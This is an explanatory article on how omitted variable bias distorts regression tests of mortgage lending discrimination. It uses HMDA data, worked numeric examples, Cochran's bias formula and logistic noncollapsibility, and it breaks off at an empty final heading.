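# Omitted variable bias in regression tests for lending discrimination

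## What does a regression test of lending discrimination measure?

A regression test of lending discrimination compares how often a lender approves applicants from different groups, after adjusting for recorded differences between the applicants. Researchers, regulators and expert witnesses use it to look for unequal treatment by race, sex or another protected attribute, which is a characteristic the law forbids lenders to base decisions on. They often interpret a gap that remains after the adjustment as evidence of discrimination. However, a lender usually knows more about an applicant than a researcher does. If the lender lawfully used a factor that is missing from the data and differs between the groups, the gap includes that factor's effect. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias.

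### The raw gap

In 2024, US lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants for home purchase mortgages and 12.1% of White applicants. García and Garriga computed these rates in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (2026) from the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The applicants also differed in income, with a median of $85,000 among Black applicants and $105,000 among White applicants. A lender that ignored race but turned down people with low incomes would still have denied Black applicants more often. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2019) that a group with more qualified members will receive more approvals even where nobody discriminates.

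A raw gap can even suggest discrimination against the favoured group. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes an invented college with four departments. Racial group I has the higher admission rate in every department (58% against 50% in department A, for instance), yet the college as a whole admits 59% of group I and 67% of group II, because group I applied mostly to the two departments that are hardest to enter. A lender with several loan programmes could likewise favour one group within each programme but have a higher overall approval rate for the other. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

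### The regression equation

Linear regression adjusts for recorded differences by fitting one equation to all the applications at once:

decision = constant + *d* × group + *b* × recorded factors + error

Here the decision is 1 if the lender denied the application and 0 if the lender approved it. Group is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one. Each recorded factor, such as income, has its own *b*, and the error is the part of the decision that the rest of the equation doesn't predict. Least squares, the usual fitting method, sets the constant, *d* and each *b* to the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

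When a denial is coded as 1 and an approval as 0, the average decision is the share of applications denied. If a lender denies 27 applications out of 100, the average is 0.27. The equation therefore predicts a probability of denial, and *d* is a difference between two probabilities. Economists call this a linear probability model. Because the model fits a straight line, its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, so many researchers prefer logistic regression, which fits a curve that stays within those limits. García and Garriga used the linear model, partly because its coefficients are easy to interpret, and ran a logistic regression as a check.

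With no recorded factors in the equation, *d* is simply the raw gap. García and Garriga then added factors in steps, using 2.8 million applications from 2024 with complete records:

| Recorded factors in the regression | *d* for Black applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 0.146 |
| Income and loan amount | 0.123 |
| Income, loan amount and loan type | 0.139 |
| Income, loan amount, loan type and debt-to-income ratio | 0.111 |

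In this sample, lenders denied 11.7% of White applicants. The last row implies that a Black applicant with the average White applicant's income, loan and debts would have had a predicted denial probability of about 22.8%. The remaining three and a half points of the raw gap come from differences in the recorded factors. In any regression of this form, the raw gap exactly equals *d*, called the residual gap, plus *b* times the difference between the groups' average factors.

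The standard error of each estimate indicates how much *d* would typically vary by chance between samples of this size. For the last row it is 0.0006, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about 10.9 to 11.2 percentage points. This interval is very narrow, but it accounts only for chance variation. If the data lack credit scores, collecting ten times as many applications would shrink the standard error but would not reduce the error caused by omitting the scores.

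The phrase "holding other factors fixed" also overstates what the regression does, since nobody actually fixes those factors. The regression compares applicants whose recorded values are alike, and where there is no close match, it relies on a straight line that can be wrong. García and Garriga found that denial rates stay between roughly 8% and 10% while debt payments take 20% to 50% of income, then jump by 15 to 17 percentage points at the 50% mark. A single straight-line term cannot fit that jump. If one group has more applicants just above 50%, *d* can include some of the jump's effect, even though the data record the debt ratio.

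### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule. Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, matches the two US terms to direct and indirect discrimination in EU law. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also uses the terms direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Act, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

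The standard American example of disparate impact comes from employment. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful because it had little to do with job performance. Jung and colleagues stress that the company's motive did not matter. Credit regulation called this standard the effects test. Consumer groups have sued over a 2026 rule that changed it, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026).

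The coefficient *d* is meant to detect direct discrimination. Suppose a lender denies everyone whose debts take more than half of their income, and more Black than White applicants are in that position. The rule will deny more Black applicants. A regression that models the debt ratio correctly will put the whole effect into *b* and give a *d* of zero, which is correct because the lender treated like applicants alike. *d* does not measure whether the rule itself is justified. The US regulators' manual for fair lending examinations, as Lam summarises it, counts differences that legitimate factors do not fully explain as disparate treatment, which is close to a description of the residual gap.

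A positive *d* does not reveal a motive. A loan officer who dislikes Black applicants would produce one, and so would an officer with no ill will who used race as a convenient proxy for the risk of default. Both would treat applicants differently because of race.

### The coefficient as a causal effect

Calling *d* discrimination is a causal claim that the lender would have decided differently had the applicant belonged to another group. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) defines this effect using the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to press charges. A loan officer with an application file is in much the same position. The description of race in the file could be changed before the officer opens it, with everything else left the same, so each file has two potential decisions, Y(b) if the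 officer perceives the applicant as Black and Y(w) if the officer perceives the applicant as White. The effect of interest is the average of Y(b) − Y(w) over the files that reached the officer. It is a direct effect because it excludes any influence race had on the decision through income or debts.

This definition still holds when there was discrimination at an earlier stage. An employer may have underpaid the applicant because of race, and the low income may then have led to the loan being denied. But the income was set before the loan officer perceived anything, so holding it fixed correctly isolates what the officer did. As a result, *d* leaves out the employer's discrimination. It also leaves out people who never applied.

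An officer decides each file only once, so no one ever observes both Y(b) and Y(w) for the same applicant. The regression instead compares different people, which requires an assumption that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Under this assumption, the officer's perception of race is statistically independent of the two potential decisions among applicants with the same recorded factors. In practice, the data must record every other factor that the lender used and that differs between the groups. Omitting a factor does not distort *d* if the lender did not use it or if it is evenly spread across comparable applicants. Jung and colleagues regard omitted variable bias as "the rule rather than the exception" and give the example of payment history. If loan officers consider it, it correlates with race and the data do not record it, the regression can suggest discrimination where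 there is none. A short formula gives the size of this error.

The National Research Council calls the group coefficient a "catchall" that mixes discrimination with the effects of omitted factors. To read it as discrimination alone, a researcher must know how the decision-maker would choose if it did not discriminate, what information it had, which of the researcher's variables it ignored, and the shape of the relationship between the factors and the decision. Few outsiders know all this about a bank. García and Garriga do not claim to, and they attribute the unexplained part of their gap to unrecorded creditworthiness as well as to possible differences in treatment.

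### The dispute over the "effect of race"

Some critics object that the effect has no clear definition, however good the data. In the oldest version of this objection, the statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause because nobody can change a person's race. The National Research Council took the difficulty seriously but still framed discrimination in terms of what would have happened to the same person had their race been different. Defining the effect as that of the race the officer perceives largely answers Holland's objection, since an experimenter can alter that perception by changing the name on a file.

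In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) sees a more basic problem than whether race can be manipulated. She argues that race is a social category built by segregation, unequal schooling and exclusion from jobs. If two applicants match in every other respect, they differ only in the outward signs of race, and she thinks it is a mistake to equate those signs with race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) extends the argument to perception. Seeing someone as Black may come with beliefs about their income or criminal record. A researcher has to decide which of those beliefs are part of perceiving race and which to control for, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is often a judgement about fair treatment presented as a technical choice.

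Defenders of the causal reading have mostly conceded that researchers must choose what else changes when race changes, and have tried to make that choice explicit. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) treats race as a higher-level description of many lower-level features, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red. Race can be a cause in the same way, provided the researcher states which underlying features change with it. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) shows that "all else equal" defines only one of several well-defined effects. At the other extreme is an effect that lets associated traits vary along with race. The choice can change a study's conclusion. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters, he found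 no preference for Hispanic candidates under the all-else-equal definition, but a clear preference when associated traits could vary.

The critics are right that data cannot determine which question a test should answer, but for direct discrimination in lending, the law largely does. In a 2020 employment case quoted by Mossé and colleagues, the Supreme Court said its test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The result is the all-else-equal effect, and omitted variable bias is the difference between *d* and that effect. It can still be hard to decide which variables to include. Adding loan type raised García and Garriga's estimate from 12.3 to 13.9 percentage points, but whether loan type belongs in the equation depends partly on whether applicants chose their loan programme or lenders steered them into it.

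### What HMDA data contain

Most public research on American mortgage discrimination starts from data collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Congress passed the Act in 1975 out of concern about redlining, or refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. The 1990 data included each applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision, and they showed that lenders denied minority applicants in Boston nearly three times as often as White applicants. Lenders replied that the difference was explained by factors missing from the data, namely credit history, debt burden and loan size relative to property value (Boston Fed, 2020).

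Since 2018 lenders have had to report much more, including the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio and the reasons for a denial. The data now cover about 95% of US mortgage activity, and FFIEC (2026), a council of federal bank regulators, counted 4,782 reporting institutions for 2025. Lenders also report credit scores, as NCRC, a fair-lending advocacy group, points out, but the public does not see them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed withholding credit scores, exact dates, addresses and the results of automated underwriting, the software that makes a first assessment of an application, from the public file, according to Banking Exchange's *CFPB gives some mortgage lenders reporting choice*. Regulators can use the fuller, confidential version.

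| Item | Public file | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sex, income, loan amount, lender, decision | Yes | Yes |
| Loan-to-value ratio | Yes | Yes |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Partly in ranges | Exact |
| Credit score | No | Yes |
| Application date and property address | Year and census tract only | Yes |
| Savings and job stability | No | No |
| Account-by-account payment history | No | No |

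The race field had a usable entry in about 85% of the applications García and Garriga studied. Some entries come from the applicant, and others from an employee who judged by appearance or surname when the applicant applied in person. Either may differ from what the person who decided on the loan perceived, and that person may never have met the applicant.

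## How does a missing payment record become an apparent effect of race?

Suppose a lender ignores applicants' group and considers only whether they have made late payments on earlier debts. It approves 90% of applicants without late payments and 60% of those with them. In group A, 20% of applicants have late payments, compared with 40% in group B. An analyst testing the lender for discrimination has its decisions and each applicant's group, but not the payment records. Jung and colleagues describe this situation in words, and the numbers are added here to show how the error arises.

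Of 100 applicants from group A, the lender approves 72 of the 80 with clean records and 12 of the 20 with late payments, for a total of 84. Of 100 applicants from group B, it approves 54 of the 60 with clean records and 24 of the 40 with late payments, for a total of 78. If the analyst codes denial as 1 and membership in group B as 1, the regression gives a *d* of 0.06, an apparent penalty of six percentage points for belonging to group B. Yet applicants with the same payment record have the same chance of approval in both groups, so a regression that included the record would give a *d* of zero.

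### The bias formula

Economists call the analyst's regression the short regression and the one that includes the payment record the long regression. *Multiple Regression*, a textbook chapter that uses mortgage lending as its example, takes the terms from the econometrician Arthur Goldberger (1991). In this case the long regression is:

decision = constant + *d*(long) × group + *c* × late payments + error

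The coefficient *c* compares applicants from the same group with and without late payments. The lender denies 40% of the former and 10% of the latter, so *c* is 0.30. Another regression describes how late payments differ between the groups:

late payments = constant + *g* × group + remainder

Here *g* is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The remainder is whatever group membership does not predict about an applicant's payment record. Since the right-hand side of this equation equals late payments for every applicant, it can replace late payments in the long regression:

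decision = constant + (*d*(long) + *c* × *g*) × group + (*c* × remainder + error)

This has the same form as the short regression, with the decision on the left, group on the right and everything else in the last bracket. But would least squares actually choose this coefficient? Least squares always leaves an error that is uncorrelated with the variables in the equation, because any leftover correlation would mean that a different coefficient fitted better. The remainder is uncorrelated with group, since it comes from a regression on group. The error of the long regression is uncorrelated with group for the same reason. The last bracket therefore passes the test, and the number multiplying group must be the short coefficient:

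short coefficient = long coefficient + (effect of the omitted factor on the decision) × (difference in that factor between the groups)

In the example, 0.06 = 0 + 0.30 × 0.20.

Ding (2024) gives the same proof in matrix form in *Linear Model and Extensions*. Statisticians call the result Cochran's formula, although William Cochran credited Ronald Fisher. The equality is exact in every sample for regressions fitted by least squares, but not for logistic regression. Because it is purely algebraic, it holds whether or not the long regression has any causal meaning, as Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) point out in *Making sense of sensitivity*. The formula gives the difference between the short and long regressions' coefficients, and the long regression's coefficient measures discrimination only if nothing else is missing. If the data also lack job stability, and the lender used it, its omission adds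 another product to the bias.

The number *c* in the formula is a difference in denial rates between applicants with and without late payments, and late payments may not cause all of it. If applicants with late payments also tend to have few savings, and the lender considers savings but the data do not record them, *c* will include some of the effect of low savings.

### The two conditions for bias

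The error is a product, so it is zero if either part is zero. Omitting a factor therefore causes an error only if the factor is related to the decision among applicants in the same group with the same recorded factors, and also differs between the groups after accounting for the recorded factors. For instance, if late payments were equally common in both groups among applicants with the same recorded factors, *g* would be zero and the short regression would be right, however heavily the lender relied on late payments.

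Credit scores are an obvious candidate, because lenders use them and the public mortgage data omit them. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) examined confidential applications and found that minority applicants had significantly lower scores and tended to borrow more relative to their resources. Jung and colleagues think that most unmeasured factors are at least weakly correlated with protected attributes. That is probably true, but a weak correlation produces a small error. If a factor raises the chance of denial by 30 percentage points and is two percentage points more common in group B, omitting it shifts the coefficient by 0.6 of a percentage point.

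Lenders' defenders often use this argument without putting numbers on it. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, gives the example of recent bankruptcies. If minority applicants have more of them and the lender counts them against an applicant, an analysis that leaves them out may find discrimination where there is none. The reasoning is correct, but naming a plausible factor shows only that an error is possible. To explain a particular gap, the factor's association with race and its effect on the lender's decision have to be large enough, and someone has to measure or at least bound both.

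According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), researchers have compared adjusted decision rates in nearly every field where they study discrimination, generally assuming, without saying so, that they have data on all the relevant factors.

### What controlling for a factor does

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem explains why adding the payment record removes the penalty. According to the theorem, an analyst can get exactly the same long coefficient on group in two steps. The analyst first uses the other variables to predict group membership and keeps the part they fail to predict. The analyst then regresses the decisions on that part alone.

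Among 200 applicants, 100 from each group, 40 from group B and 20 from group A have late payments. If group membership is coded as 1 for group B and 0 for group A, the predicted value for anyone with late payments is 40/60, or two-thirds. The unpredicted part is therefore +1/3 for applicants from group B and −2/3 for those from group A. The lender denies 16 of the 40 from group B and 8 of the 20 from group A, so the unpredicted parts for the denied applicants add up to 16 × 1/3 − 8 × 2/3 = 0. The same calculation for the 140 applicants with clean records also gives zero. The part of group membership that the payment record doesn't predict is therefore uncorrelated with the lender's decisions.

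The short regression omits the payment record. Learning that an applicant belongs to group B doubles the chance that the file contains late payments, so the coefficient on group includes the part of the payment record's effect that group helps to predict. The fitted equation therefore cannot be used to tell whether a lender uses group itself or something more common in group B.

Real studies control for some factors. In the theorem's formula, *g* is then the part of the group difference in the omitted factor that the recorded factors don't predict. Suppose the data include income, applicants from group B earn $20,000 less on average, and within each group late payments are five percentage points more common for every $10,000 less in income. Income then accounts for 10 of the 20 points by which the groups differ in late payments, so *g* falls to 0.10. If late payments still add 30 points to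 the chance of denial, the false penalty shrinks from six points to three.

The full formula is therefore:

short coefficient = long coefficient + (effect of the omitted factor on the decision) × (difference in that factor between the groups, given the controls)

In the public mortgage data, the bias depends on the difference in credit scores between Black and White applicants with similar incomes, loan sizes and debt ratios. The raw difference in scores overstates the bias if those recorded factors already predict part of the difference.

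### Why more data do not help

Analysts usually judge a coefficient by its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a value that far from zero in only 5% of samples. The table applies this test to the lender that ignores group, using samples in which the approval rates are exactly 84% and 78%. The last column gives the approximate chance that a random sample of that size would show a significant gap.

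| Applicants per group | Apparent penalty | Standard error | t | 95% interval | Chance of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 points | 5.5 points | 1.1 | −4.8 to 16.8 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 1.7 points | 3.4 | 2.6 to 9.4 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 6 points | 0.6 points | 10.8 | 4.9 to 7.1 | Almost 100% |

With 100 applicants per group, the analyst would usually find nothing conclusive, but with 1,000 the analyst would nearly always find a significant penalty against group B, even though the lender never considered group membership. A larger sample makes this wrong conclusion look more secure because the estimate converges on six points, which is the actual gap between the groups.

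In national data, where García and Garriga's standard error was only 0.0006, even trivial omissions can make the race coefficient statistically significant. If an unrecorded factor raises the chance of denial by five points and is five points more common among Black applicants with the same recorded factors, omitting it biases the estimated racial gap by only a quarter of a percentage point. That bias alone would give a t-statistic of about 4. Significance therefore provides almost no information about discrimination at this scale. The size of the coefficient is more informative, because an omitted factor can explain a large gap only if its effect on denial multiplied by the racial difference in its frequency is also large.

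### Imperfect substitutes

When the factor itself is unavailable, analysts often control for something related to it. Suppose the data contain a credit score that is only ever high or low. It is low for 80% of the applicants with late payments and high for 80% of those without, in both groups. The lender continues to decide on the payment record and doesn't use the score. With equal numbers of applicants in the two groups, the analyst would find the following:

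| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score: share with late payments | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Low score: share denied | 25.0% | 31.8% | 6.8 points |
| High score: share with late payments | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| High score: share denied | 11.8% | 14.3% | 2.5 points |

A regression on group and score estimates a penalty of about 4.1 points. This is an average of the 6.8-point and 2.5-point gaps, with more weight on the high scorers because there are more of them. Controlling for the score has removed less than a third of the error. With 1,000 applicants per group, the false penalty would still be statistically significant, with a t-statistic of about 2.4.

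A low score is weaker evidence of late payments in group A than in group B, because late payments are rarer in group A. Half of group A's low scorers are reliable payers, compared with only about a quarter of group B's. Applicants with equal scores therefore still differ by group in their average payment records, and the lender responds to that difference. A more accurate score would reduce the apparent penalty, but slowly. A score that classified 90% of applicants correctly would leave a penalty of 2.5 points, and one that classified 95% correctly would leave 1.4 points.

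Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, demonstrated the same problem with an obviously false effect of ice cream sales on drowning. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the actual temperature. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales still appeared significantly related to drowning 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

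Their results also confirm that false positives become more common in larger samples. For measures with a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally accept, they calculated a false positive rate of 9% in a study of 300 people and 25% in a study of 30,000, compared with an intended rate of 5%. The rate was higher in the larger study even though they assumed correlations only half as strong. Lending data contain many imperfect measures. For example, the public mortgage file gives some debt-to-income ratios only as ranges, so two applicants in the same range may have looked quite different to the lender.

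When a missing factor has two values, adjusting for a poor substitute gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the truth, provided that the factor pushes the outcome in the same direction in both groups. *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2011) proved this, assuming also that the substitute is wrong at the same rates in both groups, whatever the outcome. Epidemiologists had believed for decades, based on an unproved 1980 argument, that such a substitute could do no harm, but the proof showed that this requires the condition about direction.

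The credit score above meets these requirements, and its 4.1 points lie between six and zero. The condition about direction is also easy to accept in lending, since late payments are unlikely to help applicants from one group and hurt those from the other. Equal error rates are more doubtful. If the score mislabelled reliable payers more often in group B, perhaps because they had shorter credit histories, the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover factors with three or more levels. Ogburn and VanderWeele cite earlier work showing that adjusting for such a factor when it is misclassified can increase the error or reverse its direction. Analysts who sort credit scores into three or more bands therefore cannot assume that the true figure lies further in the direction the estimate moved.

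### How an omitted factor hides discrimination

By the same formula, an omitted variable can also hide discrimination. A different lender, one that does discriminate, might approve 90% of group A applicants with large savings and 70% of those without, but only 84% and 64% of the corresponding applicants from group B. Group B's approval rate is then six percentage points lower at each level of savings. But half of group B's applicants have large savings, compared with a fifth of group A's, and the data do not record savings.

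The approval rate is 74% in both groups. Savings lower the chance of denial by 20 points and are 30 points more common in group B, so the error is −0.20 × 0.30 = −0.06. This exactly cancels the real penalty of 0.06, and the short regression gives a *d* of zero. If the lender had treated group B as it treated group A, it would have approved 80% of them, so 60 of every 1,000 applicants from group B were denied a loan because of their group. Adding more applications would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

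A group that faces discrimination could plausibly have stronger applicants in some respects. If people in group B expected lenders to turn them down, those with little saved might not apply, and those who did apply would have better files on average than applicants in group A. Discrimination would then have helped to create a difference in savings that hides it in a regression that omits savings.

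Omitting a factor that lenders use can make the apparent effect of race too small as well as too large, though discussions tend to focus on the false accusations that an overestimate can cause. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) warns that if lenders use an unrecorded factor such as cash reserves, including it might shrink the race coefficients, reduce them to zero, reverse their signs or make them larger. In *Under-specified Models and Detection of Discrimination*, Dietrich (2005) studied the models that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, estimates during fair lending examinations. He found that leaving variables out made an important difference to the estimated effect of race, with no consistent pattern in the direction of the change. It also changed which loan files the models selected for closer review, so an omission could send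 examiners to the wrong applicants.

A small coefficient therefore needs the same scrutiny as a large one. In one exercise, the course text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) adds race to a regression, gets a t-statistic below 1.96, and concludes that the variable "doesn't bring much to our model". This is a reasonable way to decide whether a variable improves a prediction, but as a test of discrimination it would clear the lender in the savings example, where race adds nothing to the prediction because an unrecorded strength offsets the penalty. The omitted variable formula appears directly after this exercise in the text, which is a good reason to apply it to the exercise.

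### Three explanations for the same coefficient

Lenders that behave very differently could all produce approval rates of 84% and 78%. The lender in the first example did so by reading payment records. A lender without access to those records could do so by reasoning that late payments are more common in group B and holding that against everyone in it. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a lender uses group membership to guess a characteristic it cannot see. A prejudiced lender could produce the same rates because its loan officers dislike group B. The table covers the case in which neither the guessing lender nor the prejudiced one uses individual payment records.

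| Lender | Approves in group A: clean record / late payments | Approves in group B: clean record / late payments | Short coefficient | Long coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads payment records | 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% | 6 points | 0 |
| Guesses from group | 84% / 84% | 78% / 78% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Is prejudiced | 84% / 84% | 78% / 78% | 6 points | 6 points |

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, set out these competing explanations for the credit gaps that researchers have found in the United States and Europe. They give an applicant's expected future income as an example of a factor that a lender might see and a researcher might not. They add that a lender may rely on an inaccurate stereotype, which they class with prejudice as bias. A lender that believed 60% of group B had late payments, when the true figure was 40%, would penalize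 the group more than it would if its estimate were accurate.

Using an applicant's group to guess their payment history is unlawful in both the United States and Britain, even when the guess is accurate on average, as Dobbie and colleagues note. In the table, an applicant from group B who has never missed a payment has a 78% chance of approval because other people in the group have missed payments, while an applicant from group A with late payments has an 84% chance. The lender that reads the records judges each applicant on their own payment history.

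An analyst who obtained the payment records could tell the record-reading lender from the other two, because only that lender's coefficient would fall to zero when the records were added to the regression. In practice, this seldom resolves the question. If six points remained, the lender could reply that its officers had also considered expected income, leaving the analyst with another omitted variable. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that statistical discrimination and omitted variable bias may be impossible to tell apart without direct evidence that the lender used ethnicity or sex in its decisions. A written policy or an officer's emails might provide that evidence.

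Even with payment records, an analyst could not tell the guessing lender from the prejudiced one, because both make the same decisions. The difference hardly matters for a claim of direct discrimination, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that more competition or more loan examiners from minority groups may be the best remedy for prejudice and false stereotypes, and that enforcing existing law is likely to work best against statistical discrimination. Neither approach would change the decisions of a lender that had only read payment records, and the legal question there would be whether those decisions were indirect discrimination.

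## Can the direction of the error be known in advance?

Critics of discrimination studies usually assume that omitted factors bias the race coefficient upward. Minority applicants have weaker credit records on average, and lenders deny applicants with weak records more often. The bias is the product of these two relationships. Both would be positive, so a regression that lacks some credit factors could only exaggerate discrimination. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022) describes this as a primary criticism of earlier research.

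If the argument held, a short regression would be useful despite its omissions, because its residual gap would be an upper bound on direct discrimination. A lender that passed the short regression would also pass the long one. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), use this reasoning in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*. They write that their residual gaps suggest an upper bound on the effect of discrimination across the whole market. In a footnote, they add that the bound does not apply to smaller populations, such as one lender's borrowers.

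Trusting a short regression that finds no gap could also save a regulator money. Dietrich (2003), in *Under-specified Models and Detection of Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, the working paper that preceded his 2005 article, describes this saving as one of the main arguments for starting a bank examination with only the data available electronically. Examiners who found no gap could stop before entering any data from paper files.

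The premise about credit records is well supported. Bhutta and colleagues report that in 2018 and 2019 the average credit score of Black mortgage applicants was more than 40 points below that of White applicants. But the conclusion also requires the omitted factors, on balance, to bias the estimate in the same direction, and it assumes that omissions affect a logistic regression in the same way as a linear one.

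### Several omissions at once

Basu (2018), in *When Can We Determine the Direction of Omitted Variable Bias*, points out that in a linear regression with one omitted factor, an analyst needs only two signs to determine the direction of the bias: the sign of the factor's effect on the outcome and the sign of its association with the variable of interest. With several omitted factors, the bias is the sum of the products of each factor's effect and association. If some products are positive and others negative, the analyst also needs to know how large they are.

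Combining the two examples from the previous section shows this. Suppose a lender ignores group but considers both late payments and savings, each with the same effect on denial and the same difference between the groups as before. Assume also that the two factors are unrelated within each group.

| Factors in the regression besides group | Error from omitting late payments | Error from omitting savings | *d* |
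|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6 points | −6 points | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | −6 points | −6 points |
| Savings | +6 points | 0 | +6 points |
| Late payments and savings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regression with neither factor happens to give the right answer. The lender falsely appears to favour group B if only the payment records are added, and to penalise it if only the savings data are added. In *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, Steiner and Kim (2016) showed that when two factors are unrelated to each other and their biases offset, adding one to a linear regression always increases the error if the factor still missing contributes more than half as much bias as the one added.

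Basu calculates how often the direction would be clear if the signs were random. With five omitted factors, all five products would have the same sign about 6% of the time, and with ten, about 0.2% of the time. These figures are too low for lending, where the signs are far from random. Late payments clearly count against an applicant, and many measures of creditworthiness are worse on average for minority applicants. But even when most of the signs are known, one large factor that favours minority applicants can outweigh several small ones that do not.

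Average credit records can also suggest the wrong direction for the error, because the bias depends on the difference between applicants with the same recorded factors. In the earlier example with income, group B's lower earnings alone predicted a 10-point difference in late payments. Suppose the actual difference were only six points. Group B would still have weaker payment records overall, but at any given income, late payments would be four points less common in group B than in group A. Since late payments add 30 points to the chance of denial, omitting the payment record from a regression that includes income would lower *d* by 0.30 × 0.04, or 1.2 percentage points, and could hide discrimination.

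### Log-odds and the logistic coefficient

Researchers and bank examiners typically model lending decisions with logistic regression, for which the bias formula is not exact. Logistic regression works with odds. If a lender denies 25% of applicants, the odds of denial are 25 to 75, or one-third. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in this case −1.10. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can predict them with an ordinary linear equation:

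log-odds of denial = constant + *d* × group + *b* × recorded factors

The coefficient *d* is now a difference in log-odds between comparable applicants from the two groups. Raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power *d* converts it into an odds ratio. A *d* of 1.10, for example, means the odds of denial are three times as high for group B.

On this scale, even an omitted factor that is unrelated to group can change the coefficient. In the next example, the lender does discriminate, and half of the applicants in each group have late payments.

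| Applicants | Denied in group A | Denied in group B | Difference | Odds ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| Late payments | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| All | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 2.3 | 0.85 |

In one example, a lender triples the odds of denial for group B whatever the applicant's payment record, and the two groups have identical payment records. A logistic regression gives a coefficient for group B of 1.10 when the record is included and 0.85 when it is omitted. A linear regression puts group B's denial rate 20 percentage points higher in both cases.

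The logistic coefficient changes because the relationship between odds and probability is curved. Tripling the odds adds 15 points to a 10% chance of denial but 25 points to a 50% chance. The short regression averages the probabilities before converting them to odds, which gives a different answer from comparing the odds within each payment category. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio noncollapsibility. Its effect can be much larger than in the table. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 for every kind of patient, yet the odds ratio for all patients together is only about 1.6.

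*Rothman diagrams* (2023) shows geometrically that this scale effect always moves the coefficient toward zero but never past it. The effect makes discrimination look smaller but cannot hide it completely. It disappears if the lender does not discriminate, so it cannot produce a false accusation. Omitting a strong predictor can also make a real penalty harder to detect. Daniel and colleagues explain that in randomized trials, including such a predictor in a logistic regression increases the chance of finding a real effect, even though it raises the standard error. By the same reasoning, a bank could pass a regression that omits a factor and fail one that includes it, even if the factor were equally common in both groups.

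In lending data, the scale effect usually comes mixed with ordinary omitted variable bias. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, simulated 1,372 combinations of sample size and effect size and found that the two effects can reinforce or offset each other. Suppose 60% of group B's applicants in the table had late payments, instead of half. The lender would then deny 55% of group B and, as before, 30% of group A. Omitting the payment record would raise *d* from 20.5 to 25 percentage points in a linear regression, as the common argument predicts, but would lower *d* from 1.10 to 1.05 in a logistic regression on the same applications.

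Converting logistic results back into probabilities removes most of the scale effect. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, simulated samples of 3,000 observations in which two unrelated factors influenced a yes-or-no outcome equally. Omitting one factor reduced the other's coefficient from 1.00 to 0.66, but its average effect on the predicted probability stayed at 0.129. The average effect was almost as stable when he gave the omitted factor other distributions. An analyst comparing a short logistic regression with a long one should therefore compare average differences in the probability of denial, although these are still subject to ordinary omitted variable bias.

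### Lee's conditions

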